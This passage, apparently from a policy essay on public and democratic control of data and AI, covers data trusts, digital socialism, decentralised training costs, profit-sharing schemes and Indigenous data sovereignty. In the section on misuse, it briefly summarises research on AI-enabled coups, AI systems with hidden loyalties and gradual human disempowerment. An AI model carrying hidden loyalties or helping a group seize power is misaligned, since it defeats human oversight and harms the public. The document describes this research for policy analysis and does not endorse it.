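Under a law that leaves data to individual choice, both organisations are judged by whether the household agreed, got a fair price and can withdraw. Watercorp could pass this test by obtaining real consent, while Waterorg would fail if it recorded a single unwilling household. Anyone who distrusts Watercorp but thinks Waterorg is acting responsibly needs a different test.

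Individual withdrawal also works badly for the objectors themselves. If only one objector, whom Viljoen calls Cate, withdraws, Waterorg can still estimate her habits from similar households nearby. If many people withdraw, the authority plans badly for everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town has 6,000 homes that each use 300 litres a day and 4,000 homes with gardens that each use 500, for a total of 3.8 million litres. Half of the homes with gardens opt out. The remaining 8,000 homes use an average of 350 litres, so the authority plans for 3.5 million litres and runs short by 300,000. To correct the error, it would need more data, such as which homes have gardens. In a drought, the shortfall would hurt most in the districts that were already driest.

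Viljoen therefore contrasts two legal ideas of data, as an "individual medium" and as a "democratic medium".

| Question | Data as an individual medium | Data as a democratic medium |
|---|---|---|
| Who has an interest in the data? | The person it describes | Everyone it may affect, including people who supplied none |
| What makes collecting it wrong? | The person did not consent or received too little | People have no equal say in its purposes, or it helps to oppress a group |
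| What is the remedy? | Refusal, payment or a legal claim | Public institutions that represent the competing interests |
| Is Watercorp acceptable? | Yes, with real consent or a fair price | No, because households cannot decide what the data is for |
| Is Waterorg acceptable? | Only for households that agree or accept payment | Yes, even if collection is compulsory, provided that residents share in the decisions |

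Compulsory collection has precedent, since governments already require people to report their income for tax. Viljoen's models include the US Census and public libraries, which use information only for limited purposes and keep it confidential. Individuals would also keep some rights. For example, an agency could not single out one person from data meant to show general trends.

The choice looks easy in this example because the public body has the better motives. If Watercorp rationed water fairly and Waterorg sold household profiles to insurers, many people would prefer Watercorp. Viljoen could answer that residents can vote out those who run Waterorg, while Watercorp's good conduct would last only as long as its owners wished. An unfair majority vote is a harder problem. The dry districts might have a fifth of the votes, and everyone else might prefer to keep their lawns green. Viljoen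 lists special concern for minority interests among the questions democratic governance must answer, and mentions constitutional limits on public bodies, but does not say how much protection a minority should have.

### Holding data in public trust

In *The Public Trust in Data* (2021), the legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes that states and cities hold their residents' personal and location data in trust, much as the state holds navigable waters and the land beneath them for the public under the American public trust doctrine. They could let companies use the data only where this benefited the public at large. Unlike a cooperative, such a trust would include residents without requiring them to sign up, so it would cover many of the people affected by the data's use as well as those who supplied it.

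Viljoen describes a proposal by Andrea Nahles, a former leader of Germany's Social Democrats, that treats data rather like a drug patent. A company would have exclusive use of its data for a set number of years, after which the data would pass to a public trust or independent agency. Governments could also require companies to give national statistical offices secure access to their records. Barcelona has already set up a civic data trust to manage data about the city.

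Calling an arrangement a "trust" does not necessarily put data under public control. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a "smart" neighbourhood on Toronto's waterfront and proposed a civic data trust when residents protested. According to Viljoen, the plan would have increased private control over the more sensitive and valuable personal information.

### Owning the companies as well as the data

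Muldoon goes further than Viljoen by asking who should own technology companies. He uses the term digital socialism for a system in which society owns the productive assets of the digital economy, including technology companies and data centres, and the public controls the services. He compares this with data-owning democracy, in which he finds three faults.

One objection to data-owning democracy concerns the workplace. A delivery rider could hold a copy of every record of her journeys and still have to obey a manager who sets her hours and tells her what to wear. Muldoon would require every firm above a certain size to let its workers elect their managers. Defenders of data-owning democracy can reply that they aim to reform the control of data, not the workplace, and that their scheme allows worker-owned firms. Muldoon answers that such firms struggle to get started in a capitalist economy,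 especially in industries that need a lot of capital. Loi and colleagues would find it particularly hard to set the workplace aside, because managers hold the same kind of power to set terms that data cooperatives are meant to spread.

Muldoon also objects that data-owning democracy, at least in its narrower versions, covers little besides personal data. General information about a person could sell for as little as $0.0005, according to a 2013 estimate that he cites, and even detailed records of the most sought-after people rarely fetched more than a dollar. At those prices, the records of the cooperative's 40,000 patients would sell for between $20 and $40,000. Medical scans might be worth much more to a company training a model than these marketing data, but Muldoon's point does not depend on the price. Google profits from search histories because it can show advertisements to billions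 of people on its own search engine, and a cooperative with the same histories would have no such platform. Uber and Airbnb rely much less on advertising, so spreading the ownership of data might hardly affect them.

Muldoon's remaining objection is that private investors would still decide which technologies get funding. Consumers can refuse to buy a product but cannot fund one that investors have ignored. In the hospital example, the cooperative can only accept or reject the companies that apply to it, so if no company wants to build a model for a disease that mainly affects poor people, the cooperative's members have nothing to vote on. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because it applies however widely a society spreads its data.

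Muldoon's own solution is the least developed. The public would decide how much to invest and in what, and much of the wealth billionaires now hold would go into democratically managed funds. Muldoon accepts that people lack the time and knowledge to vote on every detail. He cites Aaron Benanav, who proposes that they act through democratic associations of producers and consumers, but acknowledges that socialists disagree about which institutions would work best.

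### Socialism without a command economy

Under digital socialism in this sense, political parties would still compete in free elections and worker-owned firms would hold much of the economic power, with no single state plan. Muldoon wants each service to be run by the most local body that can do so fairly and sustainably. Couriers might own their delivery app as a cooperative. Ride-hailing and short-term rentals need more capital, so a city could run them alongside its transport and housing. A search engine or social network would need a national or international owner.

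Workers would share decisions with users. Muldoon says that if the engineers of a social network used by billions of people took it over, they would recreate the present inequality in another form. Under this scheme, society owns the assets in common, while many separate groups make the decisions and share in the value. Only ownership could be centralised, and often it is not, since the owner may be a town.

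Muldoon thinks data-owning democracy could be a step towards such an order, but payments for data could also make it harder to achieve. In the last quarter of 2021 Facebook earned $60.57 per user in the United States and Canada and $4.89 per user in Asia and the Pacific, so a global data market would probably pay people in poorer countries far less. Once people depended on income from their data, public services that could not match the payments would find it harder to attract users.

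Sceptics can object that public and democratic ownership requires an improbable transformation of the whole economy. Muldoon largely agrees about the difficulty, writing that digital socialism is impossible without democratic socialism. Technology companies would also resist fiercely. They ran a campaign of about $100 million after California tried to treat gig workers as employees, and would presumably spend more to keep their assets. Cooperatives and civic platforms are easier to introduce, which is a good reason to try them first, but Muldoon's complaint that they change too little would remain.

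### Four benchmarks for public control

Public ownership can serve the public badly, so its supporters need a way to judge it. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (Taylor, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) proposes four benchmarks, which rework the three pillars of data justice that Taylor set out in 2017. The same four researchers had already explained the benchmarks in *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Parliament.

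The public goods benchmark is whether the benefits go mainly to the public and public services remain intact. Lopez Solano and colleagues give the example of South Africa, where in 2012 the government handed the distribution of welfare payments to a technology firm. The firm's subsidiaries made deceptive offers that left many recipients destitute, and the state could not easily put this right because it had come to depend on the firm. Inclusion means that a system counts everyone it affects, including migrants and welfare claimants, and allows for their unequal ability to claim their rights. Contestability and accountability require ways to disagree, refuse and obtain redress through democratic institutions. Global responsibility concerns effects on people abroad. When WhatsApp announced that it would share more data with Facebook, European law let users in Europe opt out, but users in India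 could not.

The table applies the benchmarks to three of the organisations that might train the hospitals' disease-detection model, using the invented details from earlier.

| Benchmark | Company | Public agency | Patients' cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Poor: shareholders receive the fees, and hospitals come to depend on the firm | Good, if every public hospital gets the model | Good for the ten hospitals; others have no guarantee |
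| Inclusion | Poor: mainly richer districts can pay | Depends on whether migrants can use the service without fear of the authorities | Members count; outsiders whom the model assesses may not |
| Contestability and accountability | Complaints to the firm, or a court case | Elections and courts, if patients also have a direct way to challenge a result | Members can vote or leave; outsiders can do neither |
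| Global responsibility | Serves foreign patients who can pay | Officials answer only to voters at home | Members answer to nobody abroad |

The agency does best on public goods, but its performance on inclusion and accountability depends on laws not yet passed. None of the three does well on global responsibility, because each leaves foreign patients subject to what Fraser calls misframing.

Two data justice researchers replied to the benchmarks. Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, considers them an important vision but doubts that they can mean much without an account of the politics around AI. Powerful interests openly want to develop AI without restraint and have pushed aside attempts to govern it, especially those that defend public control or the freedom to refuse. Dencik therefore wants to connect the benchmarks to political mobilisation.

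Hintz (2025) argues in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* that institutions such as data trusts and cooperatives are necessary but not sufficient. Governments choose the purposes of AI for political reasons, and may use it to find benefit fraud rather than tax evasion. Citizens therefore need influence at every level, from the use of a particular system to the wider principles behind policy. The Data Justice Lab studied citizen juries and similar exercises in the United Kingdom, in which small groups of ordinary people discuss a policy. Participants handled complicated questions about data well, and some of their recommendations affected policy. But these exercises usually gave them no power to decide, and the organisers could frame the discussion to steer people towards accepting a system. In the hospital example, a patients' jury might recommend that the agency never share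 scans with the police, but a minister could ignore the recommendation.

Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) responded in *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people* by considering whether the "AI wars" had made data governance obsolete and what arguments there were for contesting its capture and current limitations. As the title indicates, they now see a need to govern markets, institutions and people as well as data. The two sides are not far apart. A campaign can use benchmarks to decide what to demand, but it also needs the political strength to win.

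### Surveillance, later governments and bureaucracy

The most obvious danger in public control is that the state will use the data to watch and punish people. Lopez Solano and colleagues point to the American government's use of private messages as intelligence, which Snowden exposed, and to China's use of biometric identification to track and control Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Viljoen acknowledges that any government collecting personal information for the public good risks oppression and coercion. Private ownership also carries this risk, as the sale of location records to immigration officers shows. But the risk is greater under public control, because officers who must find a seller or persuade a court face an obstacle they would not face if their own government already held the records. A public trust would need to create a similar obstacle, for example by keeping its data legally separate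 from the police.

Legal barriers last only as long as governments respect them. A water authority might promise to use household records only for rationing, and a new government might drop the promise and use the records to find out who has unregistered guests. Huq's approach offers some protection, since courts in the United States have used the public trust doctrine to stop legislatures from giving public assets away. It is less clear that the doctrine, which developed to prevent such giveaways, would stop a state from misusing assets it keeps.

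Muldoon shares the worry that nationalisation could concentrate political and economic power in state institutions, so he would divide assets among cities, cooperatives and other public bodies. This would slow down a hostile government, though a national parliament can usually overrule a city. He also admits that extending democracy to the economy seems implausible when democracy is declining in many countries and existing political institutions practise it so poorly. Collecting less data and deleting it early would be a safer protection, but public bodies would lose some of the information they need for planning. Viljoen's theory allows for this approach, because a community that expects a dataset to harm it can have a collective interest in preventing its collection.

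Critics also expect public bodies to be slow, wasteful and unresponsive. Muldoon partly agrees about the nationalised industries of the twentieth century, which often gave workers no voice and users little or no control. He expects elected managers and user representatives to do better, but does not compare how such organisations have performed. Lopez Solano and colleagues warn that public data trusts may also struggle to pay for the infrastructure they need, and the costs are far greater for a body that wants to train large models.

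### A public language model

Public institutions in Switzerland have built their own language model. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, which they developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on Alps, the centre's publicly funded supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the model, its training methods and details of its data under a licence that allows commercial use.

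Apertus came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that began with a public grant of more than 20 million Swiss francs and over ten million hours of chip time on the Alps supercomputer. That starting budget was for the whole programme, not just one model, and it does not include the cost of building Alps. Researchers and companies can download Apertus and run it themselves, and the telecommunications company Swisscom offers it to business customers. Nobody can count all the users, because people who run their own copies do not have to report it. The model does not match the strongest commercial systems.

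It does meet one requirement set by campaigners for public AI. *Public AI* (2024), a white paper that calls for public investment at every level of AI development, defines such systems partly by their permanence, meaning that public funding and operation should keep their outputs available for others to build on. A later Swiss government could stop funding new versions, but it could not recall copies people have already downloaded.

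Democratic control over the model is limited. The developers left out of the training data any websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages. This respects each owner's choice, but it is the kind of individual opt-out that Viljoen considers insufficient, since it gives no voice to people who are affected by the model but own no website. Researchers and their institutions chose the training data and decide what to build next. Swiss voters can influence them mainly through the parliament that funds the universities. Users abroad have no vote, although they are free to modify their own copies.

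## The case for concentrated production with shared proceeds

Apertus shows that public bodies can train a useful model, but it does not match the systems that the richest companies can afford to build. Some people conclude that a society should leave production to whoever can do it most cheaply and safely, probably in a few very large centres, and focus on sharing the gains. Governments could tax the producers, hold shares in them, pay citizens a dividend or guarantee everyone cheap access. A town's residents can drive without having their own car factory. On this view, the ten hospitals' patients likewise need affordable early diagnosis, and perhaps a share of the profits, rather than their own pool of data.

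This position accepts that production and decision-making are centralised, and aims to spread the value produced. It depends on the claims that concentrated production leaves more to share and that the producers will keep sharing it.

### Why size lowers costs

To train a large model, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text and work out how to adjust the model's numerical parameters. They combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update each other several times a second. Companies put them close together and connect them with very fast cables to reduce the time they spend waiting for data, because an idle chip costs nearly as much as a working one.

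In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI calculated how slow training would be without such cables. For a model with 671 billion parameters, computers on home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about eight days to exchange one full set of adjustments. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last some 5,000 years.

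Large producers can also keep their chips busy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip costs $2 an hour to own and can answer 1,000 requests an hour. Each answer costs a quarter of a cent if the chip is busy 80 per cent of the time, and one cent if it is busy 20 per cent of the time. A company with customers in every time zone can fill the quiet hours and process many requests together. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) work for a blockchain network and are designing a distributed alternative, yet they accept in *DICOMPUTE* that these advantages are substantial.

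A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion and a billion people use the model, each person's share of the cost is $1. If ten rival firms each spend $1 billion training a similar model for 100 million people, each person's share is $10.

This last argument supports training a model once, but it doesn't require a single owner. The Swiss universities let anyone copy Apertus, so its users share one training cost without depending on one supplier. But a developer that gives its model away earns little from it that a government could tax or pay out, which is a drawback for people who want to share the proceeds.

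### Training across many sites

Engineers can now avoid most of the communication that Epoch AI's calculation assumes. Each site trains for many steps before it sends a compressed summary of its changes. This method resembles federated learning, but its purpose is to pool chips rather than to keep data where it is.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that separate contributors trained over ordinary internet links, earning rewards through a blockchain. In each round the contributors computed for 20 minutes and exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so their chips were working 94.5 per cent of the time. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests. LLaMA-2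 dates from 2023, so the comparison is little guide to how Covenant-72B would fare against the best models of 2026.

Anyone could join the run without permission, but each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which cost far more than most households can afford. The system combined the work of at most 20 contributors in any round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. This spread control of the chips much more widely than a single company would, but only among a small group of well-equipped operators.

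The run was also small by the standards of the largest companies. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each word or word-piece of training text. For Covenant-72B this gives about 5 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Epoch AI found that internet-based runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional ones. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the networks would have to attract a huge number of chips.

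Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting the computing power by a third, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as one cluster. Late updates cause further losses. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, simulated a small model and found that its quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent of updates arrived on time. Waiting longer for late updates restored the quality but lengthened the run from 6.9 to 33 seconds of simulated time.

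Large companies can use the same methods, and may gain more from them. If each chip in a cluster of 1.2 million fails once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated a tightly linked cluster of that size at Google and found that it spent only 58 per cent of its time on useful work. Dividing the chips into eight groups, each able to continue when another failed, raised this to 88 per cent. In tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched the quality of ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

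Google spread the work across locations but kept control of every decision. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "distributed" training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the chips and there is no central coordinator. They expect distributed training to reinforce the dominance of leading companies, because it lets them draw electricity from many places. Epoch AI estimates in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that one company could divide a ten-gigawatt run among 23 sites for about $410 million in extra cables and switches, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings alone.

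Independent projects that want to train large models still need somebody to provide the chips. In September 2026 the Marin project began training a model with 535 billion parameters in an open run that anyone can follow as it happens. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Lori Huang and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of Nvidia, donated the computing power.

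Nobody has established how much extra it costs to get the same result with decentralised training. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), finds promising early results, mostly for models with a few billion parameters, and calls for standard comparisons of the full cost in dollars. Supporters of concentrated production can therefore cite a large gap in scale, but they have no reliable figure for how much money concentration saves.

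### Answering requests from many places

Using a trained model, known as inference, is also faster when the chips are close together. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales*, divided a 30-billion-parameter model among three computers. Communication took 17.8 per cent of the running time when the computers were in one data centre, and 56.6 per cent when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Their system answers up to 1.76 times as many requests as earlier decentralised ones, and they recommend it for work that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents.

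Dividing the work between distant data centres creates a similar delay. In the workload that *PDD* (2026) examines, moving data between centres takes 1 to 20 seconds. This accounts for most of the waiting time on requests with short answers, which make up over 71 per cent of all requests.

These delays matter less if each request goes to one computer that holds a complete model. The cost then depends mainly on the number of requests. Kakkad and colleagues give an invented example in which a central service costs $6,000 a month plus $0.0004 per request, while a pool of existing computers costs $1,500 a month plus $0.0012 per request. The pool is cheaper below 5.625 million requests a month, the point at which its higher cost per request cancels out the $4,500 it saves on fixed costs. At one million requests, the pool costs $2,700 and the central service $6,400. At ten million, the pool costs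 $13,500 and the central service $10,000.

The ten hospitals gain little from a distant data centre if their disease-detection model is small enough to run on a hospital's existing server. If they also want a large general model to answer doctors' questions immediately, the central service is probably cheaper. The economic case for concentration is therefore strong for training the largest models and for busy services that must respond immediately, but much weaker for small models and work that can run overnight.

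### Twelve is more than ten

Suppose that concentrated production does create more wealth, and that a government shares some of it. These invented incomes describe the result after all taxes and payments:

| Arrangement | Worst-off group | Best-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated production, shared proceeds | 12 | 100 |
| Dispersed production | 10 | 30 |

Rawls's difference principle favours concentration because the poorest group receives 12 under concentration and 10 under dispersal. The gap between the groups is 88 under concentration and 20 under dispersal, but this does not change the result. Choosing dispersal for the sake of equality would mean taking 2 from the poorest group in order to reduce the richer group's share by 70.

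Under this principle, however, the best-off may keep their 100 only if taxing them more would shrink production so much that the worst-off ended up with less than 12. If a higher tax would leave the worst-off with 15 and the best-off with 80, then 12 and 100 is unjust. People who defend concentration on Rawls's grounds therefore also have to defend heavy taxation, up to the point where taxing more would leave the worst-off with less.

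The principles Rawls ranks first may reverse the verdict, starting with the fair value of the political liberties. Owners with more than eight times the income of the worst-off can spend more on campaigns and lobbying than owners with three times that income. They might also run the services through which citizens find news and officials do their work, and so have influence without spending anything. If this destroys the fair value of the political liberties, then under Rawls's ranking a society cannot accept that loss in exchange for 2 more units of income.

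Fair equality of opportunity can also count against concentration, for the reasons Loi and colleagues give in discussing data. A defender of concentration could propose limits on political donations and steep taxes on inheritance. The defence then depends on whether these laws would work, and Rawls doubted that they would in a welfare state.

Concentrated production may serve equal opportunity better in one respect. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, argue that people who can pay for the best AI services in effect borrow abilities, and can overtake others who spent years acquiring them. If dispersed production made good systems scarce, poorer students and job applicants would have to compete with worse tools. A central producer with a legal duty to serve everyone could prevent this. Crowcroft and colleagues want the law to recognise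 access to AI as a civil right because developers train their models on knowledge the public created, and they compare this access to the public library. But they would deliver the service through a decentralised network, because they blame central data centres for congestion and high energy use. Their argument therefore supports universal access whether production is concentrated or dispersed.

### Windfalls, funds and taxes

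In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Companies might agree while such profits seem unlikely, because the expected cost of the promise would then be almost nothing. Under an illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It owes 1 per cent of the slice between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of the slice between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything beyond that.

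Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company earns $3 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $400 billion on the remaining $2 trillion. The total, $409 billion, is about $51 for each of 8 billion people, a modest sum in a rich country but more useful to someone in extreme poverty. A clause of this kind could reach people in countries with no AI industry to tax, whom a national scheme would normally leave out.

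Later proposals rely more on governments. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the United States tax large companies at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", funded by AI companies, to help workers and communities adapt. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Anthropic published options that included taxes on the use of AI models and public wealth funds with stakes in AI. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in 2026.

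None of these national proposals has become law. The working examples are funded by oil. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund since 1982, and Norway invests its oil income in a state fund that helps to pay for public services.

A tax gives the public money but leaves companies' decisions with their owners. A public wealth fund with non-voting shares would do the same. A fund with voting shares could also influence what the companies do, which would bring it close to the democratically managed funds that Muldoon wants.

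Voluntary promises are easy to revise. When OpenAI began to take outside investment in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above the cap to the charity that controlled the company, much like a windfall clause. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the charity a stake of about 26 per cent. The charity may still receive a great deal of money, but the investors' gains no longer have a limit.

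### Misuse and the danger of a single centre

Some people favour concentration mainly because they consider capable AI dangerous. For this reason, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) that only one international institution be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and that it share the benefits fairly among its member states.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that regulators find a few large producers convenient because powerful models have needed huge, expensive data centres, which are hard to hide. Small, open and decentralised models put capabilities within reach of more people, including those who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Kryś and colleagues add that a government can order a data centre to turn off a dangerous model, but a network with no central coordinator might have nobody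 to order. No training network was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025.

Concentration may only postpone the problem. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If that is right, many others will later be able to afford capabilities that only a few companies can afford today. The delay would still be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences, for example against cyberattacks and pandemics.

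The opposing danger is that whoever controls the centre will misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse. Their concerns include AI systems with hidden loyalties and leaders who keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. Centralisation also gives thieves a single target. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralisation is good overall. They recommend asking how much risk a decentralised model adds beyond what people can already do, and note that government action may be unnecessary if such models stay well behind the leading ones.

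Security is a reason to restrict who can copy the most dangerous models, but it has little bearing on who should receive the profits or choose the directors. A guarded data centre could be accountable to an elected parliament, several governments or a board with members from rival parties, and each of these would make a private seizure of power harder. A state that took control of the centre would still be dangerous, so the security argument is strongest when several independent bodies have to approve important decisions.

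### Would the owners go on sharing?

The case for shared proceeds assumes that people without productive assets will keep enough political power to collect their share. Laine and Drago (2025) challenge this in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI with oil. Governments that depend on their citizens' work and taxes have a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, while governments that live on oil income have less reason to do so, and many neglect their people. If AI did most of the work, companies and states could get their income from data centres and would have less reason to invest in people. Laine and Drago therefore want to spread AI's capabilities widely instead of relying on payments from a few producers.

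Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, one that nobody would have to plan. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, soldiers, officials and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, votes and consumer choices could remain in place but lose much of their force. Problems in one area would also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could use their wealth to change the law in ways that could speed up the replacement of workers.

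In the earlier example, suppose that without sharing, the worst-off in the concentrated economy would have 5 instead of 12. If *p* is the chance that sharing lasts, they can expect 12*p* + 5(1 − *p*). This exceeds the 10 they would have under dispersal only if *p* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Rawls would have been more cautious, because he thought people should not gamble on the basic institutions of their society. Someone who reasoned this way would compare the worst outcome under concentration, 5, with the 10 under dispersal, and choose dispersal.

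The experience of sharing oil income gives some support to both sides. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it has kept sharing the income. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund, but not the dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans still receive a dividend, which suggests that voters can defend a payment once they are used to it, but they could not protect its size even though the politicians who cut it still needed their votes.

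Pensions are better evidence for the optimists. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments pay them large sums, and politicians who try to cut pensions often lose. However, retired people have allies among workers who expect to retire themselves, and most of them can say they paid in. People who had never had the chance to work might find it harder to win such support.

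The process is not yet clearly visible in labour's share of income. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 53.8 per cent of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But much of the fall came before language models were in general use. The McKinsey Global Institute calculated a drop from 63.3 to 56.7 per cent between 2000 and 2016, and considered several other causes, including globalisation. The decline shows that workers' bargaining position was already weakening, but not that AI is responsible or that governments have stopped responding to voters.

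Defenders of concentration also argue that large data centres are easier to find and tax than millions of separate computers, and that their owners need land, electricity and permits from the governments that would tax them. This gives voters leverage over producers as long as officials answer to voters, but only in countries that have the data centres.

Supporters of concentrated production can point out that dispersed ownership also needs political protection. A government that no longer cared about its citizens could let a few companies buy up or seize their small holdings. This weakens the case for dispersal, but a dividend would still be easier to end. A government only has to stop paying it, whereas taking productive assets from millions of owners means acting against each of them or changing property law, and the owners would have more time and means to resist.

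## The case for self-government by peoples and regions

A dividend from concentrated production lasts only as long as someone keeps paying it. Some Indigenous campaigners object to outsiders deciding how to collect, use and sell data about their people, and would still object if the payments were generous and permanent. In its strongest form, their view is that taking this authority is itself the injustice, and that outsiders can put it right only by giving the authority back, whatever this does to anyone's income.

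### Authority before income

Most people would think a country's inhabitants had a right to govern themselves, even if an honest foreign government would make them richer. Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, extends this reasoning. A people needs figures on its population, health and land to run its own affairs, and it passes on its culture through genealogies, stories and recordings. Whoever controls these records decides what to count, how to describe the group and who may learn things it prefers to keep private.

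In the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, describes how, after wars in which the British killed thousands of Māori and confiscated their land, colonial officials in New Zealand collected figures on the tribes to track the success of the government's assimilation policy. Paying Māori for the figures would not have removed the wrong, because officials would still have used them for a policy Māori had no part in choosing.

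One person's consent is not enough to justify sharing a genealogy or a genome, because both also describe relatives who never agreed to share them. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) emphasises the rights of groups over their data.

Viljoen also wants the law to go beyond individuals, but she would give a say to everyone the data affects. Māori make up about 17 per cent of New Zealand's population. In a national data trust with one vote per person, other New Zealanders could always outvote them on the use of Māori records, just as the other districts in Viljoen's water example could outvote the dry ones. Self-government prevents this by letting the smaller group decide.

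Defenders of self-government for a people have to explain why that people is a separate political body rather than one minority among many. They usually answer that it governed itself before colonisation and often has a treaty. New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and the national forum of tribal leaders counts data among them. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, although it is not a binding treaty.

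### The CARE principles

In 1998 Indigenous nations in Canada asserted their rights over data against the federal government, as Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. Their principles became known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession concerns where the data is, access concerns who can read it, and ownership and control concern who makes decisions about it.

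*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) presents a later set of principles, which an international network developed in consultation with Indigenous peoples, scholars and governments. They respond to the open data movement, under whose FAIR principles scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four requirements even if the people it describes have never heard of it. The last column of the table applies CARE to an invented case in which some patients of the ten hospitals belong to an Indigenous people.

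| Principle | What it asks | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data should help the people to develop, govern itself and reach fairer outcomes | The people's own clinics receive the disease-detection model |
| Authority to control | The people has recognised rights over the data and a say in governing it | Its council can refuse the project or set conditions |
| Responsibility | Users of the data build respectful relationships and strengthen the people's skills | The company trains analysts from the community and reports to its council |
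| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing come first, in later uses as well as the first one | Research on ancestry with the same records needs a fresh decision |

Collective benefit is one of the four CARE principles, so income is relevant. But a project that ignored the people's authority over their data would still breach the principles, however much money it brought in.

Open data lets other scientists check results and saves them from collecting the same material again. A people that restricts access gives up some of these benefits for itself and for others. Under the CARE principles, the people concerned make that choice, and supporters of the principles summarise their aim as being both "FAIR and CARE".

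### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. Five tribes own it collectively. It began broadcasting in Māori at the end of 1990, after more than a century in which governments had done great damage to the language. An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and schools shamed and beat children who spoke Māori. Later, within a generation, the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90 to 12 per cent, according to the Pulitzer Center's article.

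Peter-Lucas Jones, chief executive of the radio station Te Hiku Media, got permission from the local tribes to digitise its archive of recordings. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) recounts that elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and passed two resolutions that set the station's course. They wanted it to spread the Māori language as spoken in their own region. About 84 per cent of the tribes' members live outside the region, so the station put its recordings online in 2014. It built its own website because putting them on YouTube or Facebook would have given those companies rights to use them.

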